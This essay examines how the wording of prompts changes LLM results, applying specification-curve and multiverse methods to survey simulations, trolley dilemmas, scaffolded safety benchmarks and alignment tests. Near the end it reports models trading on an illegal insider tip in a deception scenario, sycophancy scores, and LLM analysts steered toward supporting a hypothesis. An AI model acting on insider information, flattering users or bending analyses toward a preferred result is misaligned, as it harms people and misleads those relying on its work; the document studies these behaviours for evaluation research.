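Programs are easier to score than sentences because a computer can run them against tests. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 164 short HumanEval problems with brief descriptions and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, which come from programming contests and include detailed rules and worked examples. GPT-5 mini rewrote each problem in three ways, and the table shows the average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

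| Change to the problem | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |

Only the first row is close to a pure change of form. Removing a requirement can change the task. For example, one contest problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of distinct positive integers in which no two add up to k. The altered version leaves out "distinct positive", so negative numbers are allowed and no smallest sum exists. A program that fails the original tests may be a reasonable answer to the altered problem.

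The contest problem still included two worked examples, with answers of 18 and 3, from which a careful reader could infer the missing rule. Akli and colleagues attribute the stability on LiveCodeBench to this kind of repetition. Low scores also contributed, since several of the models solved fewer than 15% of the contest problems and their scores could not fall much further. GPT-5 mini, the best of the ten models, fell from 52.5% to 48.5% when a requirement was missing.

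The small average effects again hide many changes on individual problems. With vaguer wording, a typical model newly solved 41 contest problems and newly failed 43. Sixty-nine problems improved in at least two models, and the team argues that the original wording had misled the models, for example by suggesting a familiar but wrong method. That may be true of some problems, but chance explains most of the overlap. If each model's gains had fallen on random problems, about 58 problems would have improved in two or more models. Fifteen improved in three or more, compared with about six expected by chance. Misleading wording could account for that excess, but so could a group of borderline problems on which any rewording can change the result.

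## Testing a wording claim under every reasonable analysis

Whether a rude prompt seems to help can depend on the insult, the model, the answer format, the baseline, the scoring rule and how the script handles refusals. Most of the studies described so far report one or a few combinations of these choices. A multiverse analysis reports the result for every defensible combination, and a specification curve adds a plot and a joint significance test. Psychologists developed both methods for data about people and storms.

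### One fertility study, analysed 120 ways

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They applied it to a 2013 claim by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius that fertility affects religiosity. In a survey of 275 women, single women reported less religiosity if they were in the fertile part of their cycle, and women in relationships reported more (p = 0.012). A second survey of 502 women showed the same pattern (p = 0.004).

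Durante's team had to make five decisions to get from the questionnaires to those p-values: which days count as fertile, how to estimate when a woman's next period would start, whether someone "dating or involved with only one partner" is single, whether to leave out women with irregular cycles, and whether to leave out women who were unsure of their dates. Steegen et al. listed reasonable options for each decision, taking them where possible from Durante's own publications, which had used four different fertile windows.

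For the first survey, the options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of these are inconsistent, for example because they use a woman's reported cycle length to predict her next period but a calculated length to decide whether to exclude her. Steegen's team dropped those and ran the original test on the other 120 data sets. Seven gave a significant result (6%), and the other p-values were spread fairly evenly up to 1. If fertility had no effect, about six would be significant on average. In the second survey, 88 of 210 combinations were significant (42%).

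The team then looked for the choices that caused the split. In the second survey, the effect mostly disappeared when women who were dating one partner counted as being in a relationship. A less ambiguous question would have cut the number of combinations to 40 in the first survey and 70 in the second. Preregistration would not have solved the problem, because readers would still see the result of only one combination, without knowing whether the others matched it.

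### Feminine hurricanes and 1,728 regressions

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, proposed a more formal version in *Specification Curve* (2015), a working paper they published in revised form in 2020. They count a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid, and doesn't duplicate another specification. For instance, adding 1 to a number before taking its logarithm is practically the same choice as adding 1.1.

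Simonsohn and colleagues used the example of a 2014 paper by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The journal then published four critiques, each arguing for a different analysis.

The first step was to list the choices, and they found five main ones: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which other variables to adjust for, which type of regression to use, and whether to expect an effect for all storms or mainly for destructive ones. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. In the supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) gave reasons for what they included and left out. They included a regression on the logarithm of deaths because a widely cited paper on disaster deaths had used one.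 They left out a model designed for data with many zeros because only about 10% of the storms had killed nobody.

The second step was to run every specification and plot the estimates in order of size. Marks below each estimate show which options it used, so a reader can see which choices go with high or low results. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, but only 37 (2%) were significant. The three researchers pointed out that critics could have published nearly 1,700 analyses without a significant effect, and defenders 37 with one.

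The 1,704 positive estimates out of 1,728 are weaker evidence than they may look, because all the specifications use nearly the same storms. If chance produces a positive estimate in one, it will probably do so in most. The third step measures how often that happens. The team shuffled the names among the storms at random, which removes any link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 regressions again. They did this 500 times and compared the real curve with the shuffled ones on three test statistics. The table also gives results for an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly chosen names, some distinctively Black.

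| Test statistic | Feminine hurricanes | p | Black names on résumés | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths | 0.459 | 3.1 points fewer callbacks | below 0.002 |
| Share with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 | 90 of 90 | 0.125 |
| Share with the predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 | 0.850 | 85 of 90 | below 0.002 |

The p-value of 0.850 means that 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets had at least 37 significant results. The hurricane data therefore look like data with no effect, unlike the résumé data. Agreement in sign is a weak test even in the résumé study, where all 90 estimates had the same sign. The p-value of 0.125, which counts ties as half, implies that all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets.

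The published version uses slightly different statistics. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide from Harvard Business School's RCS, lists them as the median estimate, the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction, and the average Z-value. A Z-value is an estimate's distance from zero in standard errors, so the average reflects the strength of every result rather than just counting those that pass the 5% threshold.

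### A grid for "rude prompts raise accuracy"

The same steps work for prompts, and researchers have already applied them to survey answers and moral advice. A team testing whether rude prompts raise accuracy could use the following grid.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Science, history and law, 500 questions each | 3 |
| Model | Four models from different developers | 4 |
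| Phrasing of the tone | An insult, an impatient order, a sarcastic remark | 3 |
| Answer format | One letter, or reasoning followed by a letter | 2 |
| Baseline | No prefix, or a bland sentence of the same length | 2 |
| Scoring rule | Fixed text patterns, or an LLM judge | 2 |
| Replies without a usable answer | Count them as wrong, or leave them out | 2 |

Three question sets, four models, three rude phrasings and two answer formats give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 sets of model outputs, each containing the replies to a rude prompt and to its two baselines. Each set can be analyzed in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, depending on the baseline, the scoring rule and the treatment of unusable replies, which makes 576 specifications in all. In one specification, for example, a model is asked to answer the law questions with a single letter, the sarcastic remark is compared with no prefix, replies are scored by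 text patterns, and refusals count as wrong. The four comparisons of GPT-4o with very rude and very polite prompts, which ranged from +4.0 to −0.3 points, covered a few settings of this kind one at a time.

The team writes seven prompts for each question: three with rude prefixes, three with bland sentences of matching length, and one with no prefix. With three replies to each prompt, that makes 1,500 × 7 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 252,000 replies. The eight analyses reuse those replies, so the only extra work is running the judge. For each specification, the team averages the replies to each question, subtracts the baseline from the rude result, and averages the differences over the 500 questions. A question-level test then gives a p-value.

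The questions should be hard enough that no model scores near 100%, or a ceiling effect will flatten part of the curve. Some combinations may fail. For example, if a model limited to one-letter replies refuses nearly all the insulting prompts, leaving out refusals leaves almost nothing to compare. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that researchers should report such failures, because published papers usually omit them.

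The grid still leaves out the temperature, the system prompt, the position of the prefix and much else. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no list of specifications is complete. They argue only that 1,728 specifications are much better than the one to twenty that a typical paper reports.

### Shuffling the tone labels

The hurricane study shuffled names between storms. A prompt study should swap the labels "rude" and "neutral" only within a question, because questions differ in difficulty. The table shows one shuffle for four invented questions, each with three replies to a rude prompt and three to a neutral version of it. For each question, a coin flip decides whether the two labels swap.

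| Question | Right answers, rude | Right answers, neutral | Real difference (points) | Coin | Difference after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | Swap | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −67 | Swap | +67 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | +33 | Keep | +33 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −33 | Keep | −33 |
| Average | | | −17 | | +17 |

If tone makes no difference, the shuffled data are as likely as the real ones. Using the model replies it already has, the team would repeat the shuffle 1,000 times, recalculate the whole curve each time, and count how often the median estimate, the share of significant results and the average Z-value were at least as extreme as in the real data.

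In each shuffle, all three replies to a prompt have to move together. In the earlier example of ten questions, a single question produced the whole 8-point gain for rudeness. If that question's ten rude replies move together, half of all shuffles give the same gain, so the gain is no evidence that rudeness helps. If the replies move independently, only about one shuffle in 1,800 gives a gain that large, and the test becomes a run-level test again.

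The same coin flip should also apply to all four models and both answer formats. Different models often fail on the same questions, and a phrase that misleads one may mislead the others. Separate flips would treat their errors as independent, so the shuffled curves would vary too little and the p-value would be too small.

To test all 576 specifications at once, the team would randomly reassign all seven prompt labels within each question instead of flipping a coin. A small p-value would show that some difference between the seven prompts matters, but not necessarily rudeness. For example, Joshi and colleagues found signs that any irrelevant sentence is mildly distracting. To test rudeness, the team should keep only the 288 specifications that use a bland sentence as the baseline and swap each rude prefix with its counterpart.

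### A curve whose sign changes with the model

Suppose the 576 estimates run smoothly from −4 to +4 points, with a median of about zero. A reader might conclude that rudeness does nothing. The rows below the curve could lead to a different conclusion if the marks for one model are all at the left end and the marks for another are all at the right. Sorting the estimates by model might give these invented results:

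| Model | Median effect of rudeness (points) | Positive estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.5 | 139 of 144 |
| B | +0.3 | 84 of 144 |
| C | −0.2 | 65 of 144 |
| D | −2.6 | 6 of 144 |
| All four | about 0 | 294 of 576 |

Overall, 51% of the estimates are positive, about what chance would give. They don't support the claim that rude prompts raise accuracy in general, and the joint test would rightly not support it either. But tone does seem to matter for some models, since rudeness seems to help model A and hurt model D under nearly every analysis. The median doesn't show this because the two effects cancel.

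The team should then test each model's 144 specifications separately and correct for four tests. To show that the models differ, they also need to test the difference directly, by subtracting model D's rude-minus-neutral difference from model A's on each question. A significant effect in A and a nonsignificant one in D would not be enough. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study, for example, better résumés significantly raised callbacks for applicants without distinctively Black names but not for those with them, yet Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the difference between the two effects was not significant in the published analyses. Even if A and D clearly differed, four models would be too few to show how common either reaction is among models in general.

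If the sign changed with the scoring rule, so that text patterns showed a gain and the judge showed a loss, at least one of them would be scoring answers incorrectly, because a model either gives more right answers to rude prompts or it doesn't. The team could find out which by having people mark a few hundred replies. If the sign changed with the phrasing, the result would be about particular sentences rather than rudeness. Zhang and Li, for example, found that one deferential paraphrase lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human raters.

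### Why run-level tests stay out of the grid

Many tone studies use run-level tests. Adding them would double the grid to 1,152 specifications, but the new specifications would differ from the existing ones only in their p-values, because run-level and question-level tests start from the same difference in accuracy.

Suppose question-level tests find a significant effect in 58 of the 576 specifications, or 10%. Run-level tests on the same data might find a significant effect in 403 of them, or 70%, because a model's score often hardly varies between runs. A curve combining both would contain 461 significant results out of 1,152, or 40%. That figure describes neither situation, because it mixes tests of whether the effect extends to new questions with tests that apply only to the same 1,500 questions.

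The run-level test doesn't meet the conditions that Simonsohn and colleagues set. It is not a valid test of the claim about rude prompts in general because it ignores the choice of questions. A team that cares only about those 1,500 questions should use only run-level tests. In both cases the claim determines the test, so the choice of test is not arbitrary and a multiverse should not vary it.

Shuffling would only partly solve the problem. If the team shuffled whole blocks of replies, the joint p-value would remain valid despite the run-level tests. In a simulation with no real effect, Simonsohn and colleagues built five specifications that each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, and the joint test still did so only about 5% of the time. But the plot would mislead most readers, who would see a curve full of significant results. The share of significant results would also become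 a poorer test statistic, because run-level tests would often be significant in the shuffled data too.

### Specifications that answer different questions

Leaving out the run-level test is a special case of a wider problem. A grid weights every specification equally, and critics object that some are worse than others or estimate a different quantity. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that a multiverse fails as a way to draw conclusions when its analyses estimate different quantities. Gelman was one of the four researchers who introduced the method.

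Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, uses the effect of union membership on wages as an example. Analysts disagree about whether to adjust for occupation. Leaving it out biases the estimate if people in certain occupations are both more likely to join a union and better paid. But if joining a union leads people into different occupations, adjusting for occupation removes part of the effect. Okubo first pooled both kinds of analysis. The average estimate was 1.05 times its total uncertainty, below the usual threshold of 2, and one in five estimates was negative.

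Okubo then represented the rival assumptions as causal graphs, which use arrows to show what influences what, and sorted the specifications by the graphs under which each would be correct. Union members earned significantly more under each of the six graphs that allowed an estimate. The pooled result looked fragile because it mixed answers to different questions. A seventh graph, in which occupation plays both roles at different times, did not allow an estimate, so Okubo limits his conclusion to the assumptions he considered. The hurricane claim, by contrast, stayed weak under every graph.

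Prompt experiments avoid the worst of this, because only the researcher decides which prompts are rude. But a similar problem arises after the model replies. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right with a neutral prompt, but when insulted it refuses 10% of questions and gets 80% of the rest right. Counting refusals as wrong gives 72%, a loss of 8 points, while leaving them out gives no loss. Both results are correct, but the first measures how useful the model is to a rude user and the second measures how accurate it is on the questions it answers. Their average, a loss of 4 points, has no clear meaning.

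The two baselines also measure different effects. Comparing a rude prompt with one that has no prefix measures the effect of adding a rude sentence, while comparing it with one that has a bland sentence comes closer to measuring the effect of rudeness itself. The team should therefore run all 576 specifications but summarise them as four curves of 144, one for each combination of baseline and treatment of refusals. Separating the four models as well gives 16 curves of 36. Within each curve, the question sets, phrasings, formats and scoring rules still vary.

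Researchers also have to choose which analyses belong together. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, distinguish decisions whose options are equivalent, decisions whose options are not, and decisions where the researcher can't tell. Rohrer and colleagues find the distinction sensible but warn that, without preregistration, researchers could call options equivalent whenever that suits their result. They also describe two teams that built specification curves from the same three data sets on teenagers' use of technology. One found a negligible link with well-being, while the other, which focused on girls and social media, found a substantial negative one. Simonsohn and colleagues expected such disagreements and claimed only that the method would make them easier to locate.

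### Grids that manufacture doubt

A large grid of specifications can also make a sound result look unreliable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas computed 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and concluded that many well-studied effects change sign or lose significance. Auspurg objected that most of the specifications were unjustified. In her version of one of their analyses, 1,152 of 92,160 specifications met her criteria, and the results from those were steadier. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested", since leaving a variable out can bias a result as much as wrongly including one. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, report that Modrák (2026) uses the phrase "manufacturing of doubt" for multiverse analyses that play down the choices behind the estimates. Modrák's review found that about a quarter of multiverse analyses treat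 the individual specifications as relatively unimportant.

An analyst could easily change the share of specifications that support a prompt effect by choosing which ones to include. Suppose rude prompts significantly raise accuracy in 300 of the 576 specifications, or 52%. If a sceptic adds a fourth question set that all four models answer almost perfectly, the total grows to 768, but none of the 192 new specifications can show a significant gain, so the share falls to 39%. A supporter could raise the share by dropping the models that don't respond to tone.

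AI makes it easier to steer an analysis toward a preferred conclusion. Bertran and colleagues had language models run nearly 5,000 complete analyses of three data sets, testing one fixed hypothesis for each. In some runs the instructions called the hypothesis implausible, and in others they encouraged the model to hunt for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those extremes, depending on the data set. An automatic audit rejected about a third of the runs, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions among those that passed.

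The usual defence is to fix the grid before collecting data. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering a small set of the most important combinations, since choosing which ones are "important" can itself influence the result. Preregistration protects less well against p-hacking when the model is already public. Simonsohn and colleagues add that selecting a whole family of analyses is harder to hide than selecting a single one. A reader of the full grid can see that the fourth question set is too easy, but a reader of an ordinary paper never learns about the analyses the researchers left out.

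Sometimes the doubt is justified. Steegen et al. hold that if nobody can give good reasons for preferring some analysis options over others, the only reasonable conclusion is that the data don't settle the question. Prompt researchers can collect more data more easily than most social scientists can. A study of the last century's hurricanes can't add new ones, but testing another 2,000 questions or ten more insults takes a few days.

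### What the share of significant results means

The share of specifications that are significant depends on how many options the researcher happened to list, so a share of 42% does not mean a 42% chance that the effect is real. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this mistake as the "illusion of probability", a term they take from a 2022 survey of multiverse plots by Hall and colleagues. Suppose a gain appears only with text-pattern scoring. It will appear in half of the specifications when there are two scoring rules, and in a third of them if the team adds a second judge that nearly always agrees with the first, even though the model has not changed.

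A real effect can also produce a low share of significant specifications. Suppose rude prompts truly raise accuracy by 2 points in all 576 specifications and switch one answer in ten between right and wrong. With 500 questions, a question-level test would detect this effect about 29% of the time, so on average only about 170 specifications would be significant.

Hall and colleagues suggest treating every result from a justified specification as possible, without ranking results by how often they occur. Rohrer's team calls this logically sound but unattractive, because it often leaves a wide range of possible answers and no way to choose among them. The shuffling test is more useful here, though it gives only the probability of such a curve if wording had no effect, not the probability that rudeness works. The size of the estimates also matters. If the whole curve lay between −0.5 and +0.5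 points, a user would have reason to ignore tone, whatever the p-values.

The way researchers plot their results can encourage the mistake. According to Linde and colleagues, a 2026 review of multiverse analyses by Nepomuceno and colleagues found that 72.4% of the articles included at least one plot. Nearly all the plots were specification curves or density plots. A density plot, a smooth curve showing how often each estimate occurs, looks just like a probability distribution and leaves out the analysis choices. A specification curve includes the choices but becomes hard to read with as few as 144 specifications. Linde, Sun and Chan propose a decision tree that keeps only the choices with the largest influence on the estimates. For the invented results above, the tree would probably split first on the model, which is more informative than knowing that 51% of the estimates were positive.

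## Specification curves for survey answers, moral advice and safety tests

The grid of 576 specifications for rude prompts is hypothetical, but researchers have run real grids on simulated opinion polls and safety tests. Others have tried several wordings of a single moral dilemma. Many of these tasks have no correct answer, and wording often changes the results much more than it does on exam questions.

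### Simulated voters

Some social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 60-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, ask it a question from a real survey, and record the reply as that person's answer. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, warns that very few set-up decisions can dramatically change how well the simulated answers match real ones. For the journal version, Cummins generated 252 versions of a simulated sample to measure the effect of these decisions.

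Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, adapted the specification curve to this practice. The hurricane study varied only the analysis of a fixed dataset, but in a simulated survey each change to the prompt produces new data, so researchers' choices start before the analysis. Crainic and colleagues varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

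The partisan gap, the difference between the answers of simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans, kept its direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. A shuffling test put the threshold for chance near 49%, so the gap does not depend on one lucky prompt. Still, about one specification in six on the third question did not show the usual gap, and a researcher who had tried only one of those prompts would have reached a different conclusion.

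To see which choices mattered most, they calculated eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in the answers that goes with one choice:

η² = variation between the averages for each option / total variation,

where variation means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Suppose two models answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. With one framing they answer 3 and 4, and with another 5 and 6. The overall average is 4.5, and the four squared distances from it add up to 5. The framing averages are 3.5 and 5.5, each one point from the overall average, so the variation between framings is 4 × 1² = 4 and η² is 0.8. The model averages are 4 and 5, which gives the choice of model an η² of 0.2.

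On the gun-control question, framing had an η² of 0.160, compared with 0.065 for the choice of model (p = 0.008 for the difference). On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. These values depend on the options in the grid, so framing may not be the most influential choice for gun-control questions in general.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) also found framing effects when it compared nine models' answers to ordinary survey questions with their answers to slanted versions. Slanted wording moved the models' stance towards the side it favoured, by 0.74 points on the study's scale for one side but only 0.23 for the other. The models' own political leanings might explain the difference, but the design could not test that.

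### Robust but too wide

On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated partisan gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as wide as the real ones. If real Democrats and Republicans differed by 30 points, the simulated difference would be 51 to 65 points. A specification curve cannot reveal this error because it only compares specifications with one another, and they can all exaggerate the gap and still agree. Crainic and colleagues found the error because they also had real voters' answers.

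Other studies have found the same exaggeration. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three models. Simulated people's opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also much more strongly correlated than real people's.

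The exaggeration may partly explain why the partisan gap looked so robust, because a wording change that shifts answers by a fixed amount is less likely to reverse a gap twice its true size.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a specification curve for anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Anchoring was measured with an index that is 0 when the number has no effect and 1 when the estimates move as far as the numbers do. The curve covers 2,430 configurations, which combine nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. The direction of the effect was not stable across them. The index ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could make a defensible selection of configurations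 and report either that models anchor as people do or that they don't anchor at all.

Part of that range may reflect different treatments rather than disagreement. Asking a model to compare its estimate with a number is not the same as mentioning the number in passing, so each needs its own curve, as do the two baselines for rude prompts.

### The trolley and the footbridge

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers to two moral dilemmas than GPT-4o, which does not reason before replying. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large person into the trolley's path. Acting is the utilitarian choice in both, because it minimises deaths. o1-mini said yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o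 41.5%. For pushing the person, the figures were 40.1% and 0%. The researchers asked whether smarter models become more likely to judge moral questions by counting lives.

They had used one prompt per dilemma. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o again answered yes much less often (30.3%) than o3-mini (100%). But GPT-4o mini, which also doesn't reason before answering, answered yes 99.2% of the time.

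Himmelreich then tried four versions of each prompt, with 100 requests per model. Besides the original, one asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the scenario instead of naming it, and one asked whether the act was "morally permissible" instead of "Should I". The table gives the percentage of utilitarian answers.

| Dilemma | Model | Original | Order reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
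|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley | GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge | o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

Himmelreich reports effects of 69 to 100 points. Three of the eight rows changed by amounts in that range (69, 86 and 92 points). Of the other five, two did not change and three changed by 38 points or less.

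The trolley finding disappears once the prompt describes the scenario, because all four models then answer yes at least 94% of the time. The footbridge finding partly holds. When the prompt described the scenario, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing in 71% and 43% of replies, and the other two never did. The original prompt hid most of this difference because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time and o3 refused 55% of the time.

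Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low trolley score to safety refusals, which the request for personal advice seems to trigger. With the original wording, 69% of its replies contained no clear answer. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because its clear answers were also split, with 17 no and 14 yes. With another wording, "Should you pull the lever?", it gave a clear answer 97 times out of 100, and 59 of those were no.

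The rewordings are also not all equivalent. A person can consistently think that pushing someone is permissible but that nobody should do it, so GPT-4o mini's jump from 7% to 92% might be a reasonable response to a different question. That model may also be biased toward answering yes. When Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", so that yes meant leaving the five to die, it still answered yes 91% of the time. Its 99.2% on the original prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model without reasoning can be utilitarian. GPT-4o's 100% on the described trolley is better evidence, because the result held when Himmelreich reversed the order of the answers.

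GPT-4o's answers also changed even when the wording stayed the same. It said yes to the original trolley prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, with the same model version and settings, a drop of more than four standard errors. Most of the drop came from a fall in clear answers, from 51% of replies to 31%. The share of yes among clear answers fell from 59% to 45%, but chance could explain that gap because there were only 31 clear answers on the second date. In the original study the share was 57%. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters and regrets not recording the code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the server set-up.

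### Safety scores inside larger systems

Companies often build a model into a larger program, or scaffold, that may call it several times for one request. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change scores on benchmarks for social bias, common falsehoods, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks). Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered directly and through three scaffolds. In one, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

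Across 60,112 scored replies, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras checked these results with a planned specification curve of 18 specifications, which combined three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating unreadable replies. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, where the odds of a safe answer were 51% to 73% of those for direct answers.

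An exploratory specification curve varied nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which included map-reduce. Safety was lower with map-reduce in 249 of those 256, and significantly lower in 233. Results for the critic were much less stable. The critic lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement.

Gringras had preregistered 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffles. The published curves have fewer specifications and omit the joint test, and Gringras warns that counting significant results does not replace that test. The 18 specifications also reuse most of the same replies, so they are far from 18 independent confirmations.

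Both curves mainly varied how Gringras selected and analysed the replies, so they could not show why map-reduce did worse. A large part of the reason seems to be a change of wording. Most of the benchmark questions are multiple-choice, and when the model split them up, the answer options almost never reached the separate parts. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models Gringras retested, but none of it for Llama 4. The loss of measured safety is real for anyone who uses such a system, but much of it comes from missing answer options, not from the model becoming more biased or less truthful.

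The averages also hide opposite effects, as with the invented models A and D. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change over five models was 0.4 points.

### Rewording tests of honesty and lawbreaking

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, often test models on a few hand-written scenarios. In a five-day training project in 2026, a small team checked how much the phrasing of such tests matters and published the results on a blog. They gave 14 models three tests, on honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, and reworded the prompts in 26 ways, from adding typos to changing the sentiment.

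The results were mostly noise. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and deeper changes of wording did not have larger effects than superficial ones. The only consistent result was that presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. With 26 rewordings and three tests, some patterns will appear by chance, so this one needs replication. On the sycophancy test, rewording a prompt changed scores more than repeating it did for almost every model. Each test had only two or three basic prompts, too few to tell whether the same would happen with others.

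Another group instead tested one scenario in depth. The scenario comes from a 2024 study of deception by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which a model works as a stock trader for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. The group wrote 36 versions with different names, punctuation, formatting or phrasing and ran each 300 times on seven models.

Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models never traded on the tip. How often the other four did depended heavily on the wording, and three of them traded in 0% of attempts with one version and between 70% and 88% with another. Changing only the company name raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 43.0% (Meridian Partners) to 88.3% (Phoenix Asset Management). With 300 attempts per version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points between two equally risky versions.

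As with prompt layouts, the gap between the best and worst of 36 versions is much larger than the gap between two typical ones. Some of the full rewrites changed small facts, such as the size of the stock's loss. Even so, the effect of changing only the company names shows that a single figure for how often a model breaks the law in this scenario means little. The original version produced more lawbreaking than the average rewrite, possibly because later models had been trained on text about the scenario and imitated the behaviour in the published study.

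### Why opinions may move more than accuracy

Rewording a prompt may change a model's response less when the question has a correct answer. Suppose a rewording multiplies the odds of one answer by 2.7. If the model was evenly split between two answers, the probability of that answer rises from 50% to 73%. If the model already gave it a probability of 99%, the probability rises only to about 99.6%. A model that has learned the capital of France is in the second situation, but one playing a voter or answering a trolley problem may be much closer to the first.

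Averaging over many questions can also hide the effects of wording. The correct option on a benchmark is sometimes A and sometimes D, so a prompt that pushes a model towards A helps on some questions and hurts on others. When the whole test is one dilemma, no other questions offset a push towards "yes". In the Wharton team's "please" experiment, results on single questions moved by more than 60 points while the average barely moved. A moral dilemma or an insider-trading scenario is a one-question test, so its wording effects are more fairly compared with those single-question changes than with the average.

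Some of the evidence fits the idea that a model's responses vary less across prompts when the question has a known answer. Çelebi and Penczynski found that layout mattered more when the prompt defined the categories only vaguely. Gringras asked five models 220 questions with and without answer options.

| Test | Safe or correct with options | Safe or correct without options | Difference (points) |
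|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (opinions) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Results moved most on the opinion questions, but they moved more on the MMLU questions, which have correct answers, than on the bias questions. The figure for facts about AI comes from only ten questions, and its interval runs from −16 to +15. A script scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the others, so the scoring may account for part of each difference.

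How much rewording changes a model's answer may depend more on the model's confidence than on whether a correct answer exists. On the trolley problem, o3-mini said yes in every version where yes meant pulling the lever, and the Claude and OpenAI models refused the illegal trade in all 36 versions. Training can apparently make a model as sure of its answer to a moral question as it is of a fact. A direct test would apply the same rewordings to factual and opinion questions on which the model is equally undecided. If the explanation is right, answers to both kinds of question should change by about the same amount.

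### People respond to wording too

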